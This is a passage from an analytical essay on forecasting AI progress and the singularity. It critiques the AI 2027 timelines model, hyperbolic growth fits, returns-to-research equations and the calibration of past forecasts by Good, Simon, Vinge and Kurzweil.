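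The code that did this mistakenly made the whole multiplier grow exponentially. Only the multiplier's excess over 1 should have grown that way, as in the later model of coding uplift. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the excess goes from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the excess should be √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, so the multiplier should be 1.87. The code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06.

| Share of the gaps closed | Intended multiplier | Multiplier in the code |
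|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| A quarter | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| Half | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| Three-quarters | 3.55 | 5.10 |
| All | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The model thus overstated AI's contribution in the middle of the process. The effect on the date is smaller than the table suggests because, in the model, half of AI progress in 2024 comes from additional computing power, which AI researchers do not speed up. With these multipliers and no other adjustments, a total gap of 77 months would take about 50 calendar months under the intended formula and about 40 under the faulty one. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error shifted their median date for SC by about nine months.

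A critique by titotal revealed the error. The forecasters acknowledged it in AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, and accepted that they had joined the RE-Bench part of the model badly to the time horizon part. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. These corrections and other improvements moved Lifland's median in the simpler time horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

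The original benchmarks-and-gaps model gave median dates of 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. A revision in May 2025 moved Lifland's median from December 2028 to March 2030, with an 80% interval from February 2026 to 2095. The date depended far more on the assumption that AI would speed up research than on the coding error. According to titotal, Lifland's original median would have been four years later without any speed-up.

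### Steps that run side by side

Lifland and Jurkovic defined their gaps so that only one could close at a time, but an AI company can work on several problems at once. If the next step requires all of that work, it can't begin until the slowest part is finished.

A traditional planning method called PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique) handles this badly. For each task, the planner estimates a minimum, a most likely and a maximum length, and calculates

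expected length = (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) ÷ 6

The planner then adds the expected lengths along the longest chain of tasks. This ignores the chance that another chain will take longer. Planners call the resulting error merge bias, and PMI's *Project schedule risk analysis* warns against using PERT to judge the risk of any schedule with more than one parallel path.

MPUG, a site for project managers, gives an example with two parallel tasks whose lengths in days are like the rolls of two dice, each equally likely to be any whole number from one to six. Each task has an expected length of 3.5 days, but the expected length of the slower one is 4.5 days. Adding a third task raises that expected length to 5 days.

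Correlation reduces merge bias. If the two dice always showed the same number, the expected length of the slower task would also be 3.5 days. This is why Druker (2010) warns that correlation affects both the expected date and the spread of a schedule, but only the spread of a sum of costs.

The chance of meeting a deadline can shrink quickly as parallel tasks are added. In GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, two independent tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the chance that both do is 36%, and adding a third test lowers it to 22%. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship with 57 chains of tasks leading to one important milestone. If the chains were independent and each had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the chance of all 57 finishing on time would be 56%.

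Solomonoff's roadmap has a small merge at milestone E, which required both self-improvement (C) and reading English (D). If C and D were independent and each was equally likely to take any time within Solomonoff's range of 5 to 10 years, each would take 7.5 years on average, but the later of the two would take 8.3. The bias is small because both ranges are narrow.

It would be much larger for Lifland's gaps. Suppose work on all seven could start on the same day, each took as long as Lifland estimated, and their durations were independent. The longest single median is 18 months, but the median time until the last gap closed would be about 42 months. That is well below the 77 months for closing them one after another, but more than twice what a forecaster would expect from looking only at the longest gap.

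### Why plans run late

So far the estimates for single steps have been taken at face value. But people often underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis when they would submit it.

| | Days from the survey | Finished by then |
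|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual average | 55.5 | |

The actual average leaves out four students who had not finished when the records ended two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer. The estimates were still informative, because students who predicted a longer wait generally took longer, with a correlation of 0.77. In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues removed the bias by having students connect their past experience with the new prediction.

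Large projects have a similar record. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg found that 91.5% of projects went over budget, over schedule or both. Among IT projects, 18% exceeded their budgets by more than half, and those projects overran by 447% on average.

These results do not justify adding a fixed percentage to every AI forecast. People overestimated when Buehler and colleagues asked them to predict how long someone else would take. An outside forecaster of AI progress is more like those people, while a laboratory announcing its own goals is more like a student predicting their own work. *Self-regulation of time*, a study of how students estimate time, reports that researchers disagree about whether people generally underestimate or overestimate how long tasks take.

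Bernhardsson's data on software projects suggest another reason why plans run late. The median project took exactly as long as estimated, but the average was 1.81 times the estimate because a few projects took far longer. A manager who added up these estimates would finish late, even though each one was a good median. A forecaster who adds medians and also shortens each one out of optimism underestimates the total for two reasons.

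### Missing steps and missing routes

A list of steps can also be wrong about what has to happen. A missing step makes the forecast too early, and a missing route to the goal makes it too late. In the dice example, suppose a forecaster knows of only one task, with an expected length of 3.5 days, but there is a second task just like it. The 3.5-day forecast is too early if both tasks must be done, and too late if they are worked on at the same time and finishing either one is enough.

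| What the second task does | True expected finish | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| It has to follow the first | 7 days | 3.5 days too early |
| It runs alongside, and both are necessary | 4.5 days | 1 day too early |
| It runs alongside, and either is enough | 2.5 days | 1 day too late |

Lifland and Jurkovic included a seventh gap, "other gaps", to allow for missing steps. It makes up 9% of the sum of Jurkovic's medians, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. They had no similar entry for shortcuts, such as a new training method that closes several gaps at once, although the low ends of their intervals partly cover that possibility. Language models, for example, bypassed Solomonoff's general theory.

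Missing routes are a particular problem when a forecaster multiplies probabilities instead of adding durations. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

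Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this case to explain an error Yudkowsky has warned about. The probability for each stage should be conditional on success in all the earlier stages. A candidate who has won the early contests is probably stronger than expected, so has a better chance in the later ones. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so adding more stages drives the product towards zero. Some stages may also be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that was Silver's sixth stage.

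Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the stages is valid if those probabilities are right and every stage is necessary, so Yudkowsky went too far in calling this "a doomed methodology". In practice, though, people find it hard to imagine a surprising success vividly enough to raise the later probabilities as much as they should.

Multiplying probabilities causes a further error when each step has its own deadline. Suppose a roadmap has two steps, each with a constant yearly chance of finishing and a median duration of ten years. The chance that both finish within their own ten years is 25%, but the chance that the whole roadmap finishes within twenty years is 40%, because a quick first step leaves more time for the second. Since 40% is less than 50%, the median time for the whole roadmap is longer than twenty years, the sum of the two medians.

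Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, applied a chain of probabilities directly to Vinge's idea. He asked how likely three events were: computers reach human intelligence within a century (A), they rapidly make themselves far more intelligent (B), and this changes the world beyond recognition (C). Since each requires the one before,

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

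Nielsen argued for ranges rather than exact probabilities. He thought a reasonable person could choose anything between 0.1 and 0.9 for each of the first two, because nobody understood intelligence well enough to justify a more extreme number. For the third, he allowed 0.2 to 0.9.

| Range of views | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(C given B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest reasonable | 0.1–0.9 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.2–0.9 | 0.2%–73% |
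| Moderate | 0.2–0.8 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.3–0.8 | 1.2%–51% |

The top of the widest range is about 365 times the bottom, although no single probability varies by more than a factor of 9. If all three probabilities ran from 0.1 to 0.9, the lower end would be 0.1%. Nielsen mainly concluded that even a sceptic should treat the singularity as a serious possibility, because the estimate falls to 0.2% only if one takes the most pessimistic reasonable view at every stage.

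A commenter objected that the result depends on how finely Nielsen divided the chain. Someone could add a stage between B and C, for example that the new machines take any interest in the physical world. Nielsen replied that this changes nothing, because the probabilities of the two smaller stages must multiply to the probability of the original one. That is true if the probabilities are consistent, but the commenter's point was about the ranges. If each of the two stages also gets a range of 0.2 to 0.9, the probability of getting from B to C ranges from 0.04 to 0.81, and that of the whole chain from 0.04% to 66%.

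If the singularity depends on ten stages and none can be given a probability above 0.9, its overall probability can't exceed 35%. To keep Nielsen's upper figure of 73%, the average stage would need a probability of about 0.97, which his argument for modesty would rule out. A cap that seems reasonable for one broad question is therefore too low for each of the small stages within it.

The opposite mistake is to list many routes and add up their chances. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* notes that slightly overestimating the chance of each of many routes can make almost anything look likely. For example, adding the chances of five routes to automated AI research, at 20% each, gives 100%. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 67%. If all five depended on the same uncertain advance, such as AI learning to choose good research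 questions, the chance could be as low as 20%.

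## When each step shortens the next

Most of the roadmaps so far add up steps whose lengths the forecaster chose in advance. In an intelligence explosion, each step shortens the next, so even infinitely many steps can take a finite time, as in hyperbolic growth. But a forecaster who misjudges how much each step shortens the next repeats the error at every step, so the dates of the late steps are the hardest to predict.

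### Friday, 13 November 2026

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the best-known date of this kind in 1960. They fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of estimates of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, remarked that hyperbolic growth had returned as a hypothesis about software. The 1960 formula was

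N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people alive in year t. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles each time the remaining years halve.

Scott Alexander's essay *1960* explains the reasoning behind such a curve. More people produce more inventions, and the inventions let the world support more people. If the growth rate is proportional to the number of people, then

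dN/dt = N²/C

where C is a constant, and the solution is a hyperbola, N = C ÷ (t* − t), which becomes infinite at the date t*. Solomonoff's equation contains a square for much the same reason. The theory fitted the past well. World population hardly grew between 2000 and 1000 BC, but it doubled between 1910 and 1960.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
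| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. The formula implied yearly population growth of 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and more than 50% in 2025. Actual growth peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s and is now below 1%. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) puts the end of the hyperbolic trend at about 1970. Technology kept improving, but richer and better-educated people with access to contraception chose to have fewer children, so technological progress no longer sped up population growth.

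This failure was visible in the growth rate long before it was visible in the population totals. Growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula required, so the actual population was still ahead of the curve in 1990. Anyone who checked only the totals that year would have thought the forecast slightly too cautious, even though its mechanism had stopped working two decades earlier.

### One curve out of five

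Cam Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, applied a hyperbola to AI, partly as a joke, and got Tuesday, 18 July 2034. The fit used five measures: scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge; the amount of AI-generated text that a dollar buys; the time between major model releases; the number of recent AI papers about "emergent" behaviour; and the share of code written by the AI tool Copilot. Each had its own scale k and offset c, and all shared one infinity date T:

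value = k ÷ (T − t) + c

Four of the five series gave no date. Their fit kept improving as T moved further into the future, because a hyperbola is almost a straight line long before its infinity date. Only the count of papers fitted best at a finite T. When Pedersen left that series out, the date moved to the edge of the program's search range. A reader found mistakes in three of the test scores, but correcting them did not change the date, even by a millisecond.

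Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them is growing toward infinity. The data support neither claim. Test scores cannot exceed 100%, so they could not follow a hyperbola however fast AI improved. Pedersen also fitted the logarithm of the amount of text a dollar buys, and a straight line on that scale means exponential growth.

The paper count has a different problem. Pedersen compared the hyperbola with a straight line but not with an exponential curve, which is easy to confuse with a hyperbola over a short period. For an exponential with growth rate b, the ratio of curvature to slope is b. For a hyperbola that becomes infinite at time T, the ratio at time t is 2 ÷ (T − t). The two ratios match when T is 2/b years away. If the number of papers doubled every three and a half years, b would be about 0.2 and the count would never become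 infinite, but Pedersen's method would still give an infinity date roughly ten years after the middle of the data.

### Doublings that get 10% shorter

The AI 2027 forecasters built an infinity date into one of their curves. For the time horizon method, Lifland and Jurkovic gave roughly 40% of their probability to growth they called "superexponential", in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With 4.5 months for the first doubling, the total time for infinitely many is

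4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Counted from March 2025, that is December 2028. The 80% horizon after t months is

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.58

After the 45th month, the formula stops making sense. For 2030, titotal got a negative number with an imaginary part. titotal conceded that the forecasters could defend the curve as an approximation over a short period, since they only needed it up to the horizon required for a superhuman coder. A more serious objection is that the curve reaches infinity on the same date however capable AI is at the start.

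| Starting 80% horizon | Required horizon | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 206 | 44.6 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 234 | 44.8 |

An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds can do nothing useful. Lowering the starting horizon to that level, a factor of 60 billion, adds more than 13 years to a forecast in which every doubling takes the same time. If each doubling is shorter than the last, it adds only 15 months in Jurkovic's version and 8 months in Lifland's. A Reddit user tried this starting point in the forecasters' full simulation, and titotal reported that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median was 2035, because more than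 half of the simulated futures used other curves.

The date depends heavily on the figure of 10%, for which the original model allowed no uncertainty.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to Lifland's 20,000 hours | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

The caption of a graph on the AI 2027 website gave 15%, though the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the graph did not come from the model.

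Lifland and Jurkovic had several reasons for expecting doublings to speed up. One was that a person who can do a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month project, while going from one day to two may require more. On the curve, the doubling from one month to two takes about 60% as long as the doubling from one day to two. titotal doubted that this argument about skills applies to language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Lifland and Jurkovic also cited the faster growth since 2024, but a trend can become steeper once and then stay exponential. They withdrew a third argument, about shorter delays between training a model and releasing it, after titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion.

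titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the past closely. By 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. METR had only 11 data points, too few to choose between them.

In their reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that they should ideally have allowed for several. But they found titotal's alternative less plausible, and thought the case for speeding up becomes stronger at long horizons, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also argued that forecasters should include an important effect even when no data exist to measure it, since leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero. They calculated that someone who rejected their curve but accepted the rest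 of their model would still give a superhuman coder more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

They were right that zero is also an assumption, but the particular curve has not matched METR's figures well so far. By November 2026, twenty months in, it implied an 80% horizon of 12 hours and a doubling time of 2.5 months. METR's figures for that month correspond to about 5.4 hours and 3.6 months. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months also gives 5.4 hours. METR's switch to harder tasks makes the comparison rough, and a speed-up that starts only at longer horizons would not have shown up yet.

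### The returns parameter

A constant 10% is a guess about how much easier each doubling gets. Economists try to derive the figure from two opposing effects: better AI does more research, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. A standard equation combines them:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the research effort to improve it. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, E^λ ÷ A^β. Doubling E multiplies this rate by 2^λ, and doubling A divides it by 2^β.

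If AI does all the research, effort is proportional to software quality, so E doubles whenever A does. The growth rate is then multiplied by 2^(λ−β) at each doubling. The returns parameter is

r = λ ÷ β

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, if effort grows steadily. If r is above 1, a doubling of software leads to more than one further doubling, each round is faster than the last, and the equation gives an infinite level of software at a finite date. Growth is exponential if r equals 1, and continues but slows down if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025) organize much of the analysis in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* around whether the actual value of r is above or below 1.

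In September 2026 Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, used this equation in a working paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Li and colleagues report that the paper's central estimates were 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r 1.386. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the pattern continued, progress would become infinitely fast less than two months later. Chan and colleagues treat that as the point where the model breaks down.

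The estimate of r is very uncertain. One version has a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094, which extends well below the threshold. The next table shows the results for different values of r, with β kept at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Months for nine doublings | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 121% | 98 | Never |
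| 1 | 100% | 40.5 | Never |
| 1.01 | 99.3% | 39 | 645 |
| 1.1 | 93% | 31 | 67 |
| 1.386 | 76% | 17.3 | 19.0 |
| 2.094 | 46% | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The first doubling takes 4.5 months in every row. The tenth would take 25 months at the bottom of the interval and about three hours at the top. Late steps are so hard to date mainly because their length depends, in effect, on r raised to higher and higher powers. Near the threshold, a small change in r affects the two right-hand columns very differently. Moving r from 1 to 1.01 brings nine doublings forward by about a month, but it also means that the equation reaches infinity in 54 years instead of never. A forecaster might therefore give a reasonable date for software 500 times better than today's without having any idea when, or whether, the equation becomes infinite.

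The value of r determines whether the equation reaches infinity, but the speed depends on the difference between λ and β, so knowing r exactly would still not fix the date. If both were half as large, at 0.70 and 0.505, r would still be 1.386, but the wait would be 36 months instead of 19. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 is high. It means that doubling effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually expect a value below 1 because researchers often duplicate one another's work.

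Kendiukhov's model shows why past growth is a poor guide to what happens after AI takes over its own engineering. While human engineers are better than AI, they improve it at a steady exponential rate. Once AI catches up, it becomes the engineer, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its ability. Kendiukhov assumed that human ability was 100 times that of AI and that AI's ability doubled every 18 months, as processors did. AI then catches up after ten years, and its ability becomes infinite 2.2 years later. If the growth rate rose only with the logarithm of AI's ability, growth would still accelerate, but ability would never become infinite. The two versions are identical for the first ten years, so no measurement from that period could distinguish them. They could be distinguished earlier only if AI sped up the work before it fully caught up.

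### Delays and shortages inside the loop

The equation also leaves out anything that more research effort can't speed up. Training a new model can take months, and the model can't help with research until that's done. Li and colleagues added a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it. In that version nothing becomes infinite, however large r is and however short the delay. The philosopher Toby Ord also argues, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that an infinity is harder to reach than recent models suggest, because the time between generations of AI would have to fall rapidly towards zero.

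Growth with a delay can still be extremely fast. With an r of 1.386 and a delay of three months, the number of doublings completed eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had doubled 20 times would have doubled 40 times about half a year later. The delay keeps the forecast from reaching infinity at a finite date, but it may hardly affect the timing of a milestone that requires only a few doublings.

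Computing power may be a tighter limit, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analysed this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, and a company gets 100 times as many AI researchers but no more chips. Research output rises about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2, and tenfold if it is 1. If it is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, however many researchers are added, so software alone could not produce an explosion.

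Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity using a dataset they built on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. People did nearly all the research in those years, and AIs doing research might use computing power differently. A million AIs that had to share a fixed number of chips could spend far more time designing each experiment. But the most useful experiments may be the largest ones, and more thought cannot replace those.

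A company could also keep Li and colleagues' equation from reaching infinity by diverting a rising share of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. If that share reached 47% once software was ten times better and 85% once it was a thousand times better, growth would be only exponential. Permanently diverting half of them would only delay infinity, making the equation take about 2.6 times as long to reach it.

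### Is the loop strong enough now?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argues from current data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to keep improving very quickly, but part of that improvement comes from exponentially growing spending, and companies may need better AI just to keep up the present pace as ideas become harder to find. Naam also argues that impressive gains on tests turn into much smaller gains in real research.

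A simple calculation shows what such a weak loop would do. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement a fraction s as large, which leads to another, and so on. The total is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

A loop that would need to be five times stronger to reach an s of 1 has an s of 0.2, so feedback adds 25% to the original improvement. One that would need to be ten times stronger has an s of 0.1, and feedback adds 11%. An s of 1 or more would give an infinite total.

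These values are far below the interval that Chan and colleagues report for r, and part of the gap may come from people's share of the work. Suppose AI supplies 10% of a company's research effort. Doubling the quality of AI then raises total effort by only 10%, so the loop is a tenth as strong as it would be without people. If r is 1.386, s is about 0.14, and the loop would have to be seven times stronger to sustain itself, a factor within Naam's range. The same loop would sustain itself once AI supplied 72% of the effort, even if ideas remained just as hard to find.

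This is the best reply to Naam, but it isn't decisive. Naam means the argument to apply even to fully autonomous research, where people's share is zero. That would require evidence about how quickly returns diminish in such research, but the data Naam uses come from companies where people still choose the direction. The reply has a similar weakness, because nobody has measured the r it relies on in research done without people. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that Anthropic recently acknowledged it may be advancing at twice its 2024–2025 pace. This doesn't settle the matter, because a company can work twice as fast without each doubling shortening the next.

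Naam asks for better data and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Some economists are trying to work out which data would help. METR (2026) describes a paper by nine of them, two from METR, that sets out a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. METR needs forecasts of AI's abilities to assess the risks, so it wants to know whether to expect an acceleration.

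### When improvements arrive at random

In all the models so far, a forecaster who knew every parameter could calculate an exact date. Li and colleagues kept the same equation but let improvements arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies the software's quality by a fixed factor, and the average wait for the next one gets shorter as quality rises. The waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the usual model for events that are equally likely at any moment.

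With randomness, the software still reaches infinity with certainty if r is above 1 and never does if r is 1 or less. But the date becomes a range, even when every parameter is known. Suppose each improvement doubles the quality of the software, λ and β have Chan and colleagues' central values, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average. The time to infinity then averages 19 months and has a 90% chance of falling between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

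As the event approaches, this range narrows in months but stays the same width relative to the average time left. At any point, the average time left is 4.22 times the current expected doubling time, and the 5–95% range is 2.15 to 7.10 times that doubling time.

| Current expected doubling time | Average time left | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 7.1 months |
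| 1 week | 4.2 weeks | 2.1 to 7.1 weeks |
| 1 day | 4.2 days | 2.1 to 7.1 days |

This happens because each doubling shortens all future waiting times by the same 24%, so the distribution of the remaining time shrinks but keeps its shape. The next doubling always accounts for about 42% of the variance in the remaining time, and the next three together for about 80%. Later doublings contribute little because they are over so quickly.

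This makes the current doubling time a better basis for planning than a calendar date. Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare a response and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time. It must start while the expected doubling time is at least 12 ÷ 2.148, or 5.6 months. Li and colleagues' example begins at 4.5 months, which is already too late for a 95% chance.

The range is wider when progress comes from a few large improvements than from many small ones, because the random waits average out less. Li and colleagues also calculated how long a perfectly informed observer would need to tell this kind of acceleration from steady exponential growth, with a 5% risk of error either way. The times in the next table are in months.

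| Each improvement multiplies quality by | Average time to infinity | 5–95% range | Chance within a year | Average time needed to detect acceleration | Average time left after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | Almost none | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Real progress includes small engineering gains and occasional large ones, such as a new training method, and nobody has measured the proportions. A real observer would also do worse than the one in the table, because the table's observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows in advance what rate of acceleration to look for.

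Uncertainty about r has a much larger effect than the randomness of arrivals. Li and colleagues removed the random arrivals and drew r from a lognormal distribution that matches the interval of 0.727 to 2.094. This gives r a 74% chance of being above 1. In those cases, the median time to infinity is 17.3 months, but 15% of them take more than five years and 7% more than ten. In the other 26% of cases, infinity is never reached, and including them raises the median to about 27 months.

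The average wait is infinite even if r is certainly above 1, because the distribution allows values arbitrarily close to 1, and those give enormous waits. For long waits, the chance of exceeding t months is about 8.7 ÷ t. If a forecaster counted every wait longer than ten years as exactly ten years, the average would be finite, but each doubling of that limit, to twenty years, then forty, and so on, would add about six months to it. The average is as useless here as it was for Davidson's formulas, even though success is certain, so a forecaster should report the median and the chance of missing particular deadlines.

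Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations of their theorems, not as forecasts of AI. They assume that every improvement is positive and independent of the others, that λ and β stay constant, and that computing power and data never run short. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, which would prevent the infinity. The 17 or 19 months also count only from the point when AI does all the research. To turn them into a calendar date, a forecaster would first need a date for that milestone, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the automated coder, an earlier milestone, are already 26 months apart.

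## Checking singularity forecasts against the record

A daily weather forecaster can soon check whether it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Singularity forecasters have no such record, despite making many forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018, and mentions 19 surveys, the earliest from 1972. Nearly all of these forecasts concern the same event, so they will be tested against a single date.

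### What calibration requires

A calibration check requires many resolved forecasts. The events must be similar enough for past performance to be relevant, and separate enough that one surprise does not determine every outcome. Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the true date either 80% of the time, as they should, or only 50% of the time, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. One success raises the chance that the forecaster is well calibrated from 50% to 62%. An evaluator would need 28 independent forecasts to tell the two possibilities apart with no more than a 5% risk of error either way, and would judge the forecaster well calibrated if at least 19 of the intervals contained the true date.

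A single date gives just as little evidence about which of two forecasters to trust. Suppose that in December 2026, both use lognormal distributions, but one expects the singularity in 10 years, with an 80% interval of 4 to 25 years, and the other expects it in 20 years, with an 80% interval of 8 to 50 years.

| Year the event arrives | Earlier forecaster (2030–2051) | Later forecaster (2034–2076) | Odds the date gives |
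|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | Inside the interval | Outside | 4.1 to 1 for the earlier forecaster |
| 2036 | Inside | Inside | 1.6 to 1 for the earlier forecaster |
| 2046 | Inside | Inside | 1.6 to 1 for the later forecaster |
| 2066 | Outside | Inside | 4.1 to 1 for the later forecaster |

Even if the event arrives in exactly the year the earlier forecaster named, the evidence favours that forecaster by only 1.6 to 1.

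The steps of a roadmap seem to offer more results to score, but they share causes. Lifland and Jurkovic gave their seven gaps a correlation of 0.7. For judging whether a forecaster's durations are generally too long or too short, n results with correlation ρ are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With seven gaps this comes to 1.35. A roadmap with a thousand such steps would still be worth only 1.43, because whatever slowed one step would probably have slowed the rest.

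Definitions also change before anyone can score the forecasts. The AI 2027 forecasters first gave dates for a superhuman coder and now give dates for an automated coder. METR has replaced many of the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. Both changes were improvements, but they make it harder to compare an old forecast with a new result.

### Dates that have passed and dates still open

Six of the nine forecasts below have failed, and the other three are still open in December 2026.

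| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Forecast date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 1909 | Technological progress becomes "a straight line to infinity" | By 2025 | Failed |
| I. J. Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Failed |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines cause an explosion in science | 1978 | Failed |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Failed |
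| I. J. Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Failed |
| Herbert Simon | 1960, reprinted 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can | Within 20 years | Failed |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | From 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction. His forecast failed, as did von Foerster's forecast of infinite population, whose date passed in November.

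In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts of Good's and Simon's forecasts. Good's 1959 guess was "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. The wait has now lasted 67 years. If Good's factor of 1.5 represented one standard deviation, the chance of a wait at least that long was about 1 in 700.

But Good's range applied only if someone built the machine within a century, which he considered "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If he meant a 60% chance, he left a 40% chance that nobody would build it before 2059, so its absence in 2026 would not be very surprising. Quoting the range without that condition makes Good sound far more certain than he was.

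In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed a date of 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He based the cost on the number of neurons in the human brain but gave no reasoning for the date. He also allowed that people might have to settle for machines that translated languages and wrote uninspired poetry. By 1970 his central date was 1994, sixteen years later than his 1962 guess. His 1965 forecast is the hardest to fault because "more probable than not" could mean a 51% chance, and such events fail to happen almost half the time.

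Simon's forecast is usually dated to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. He expected machines to be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI, because the same passage predicts that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as rough manual work. That context affects how to read Simon's expectations about employment, but his claim about what machines would be able to do was still wrong, whether one counts from 1960 or 1965. In a 1957 talk, he also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

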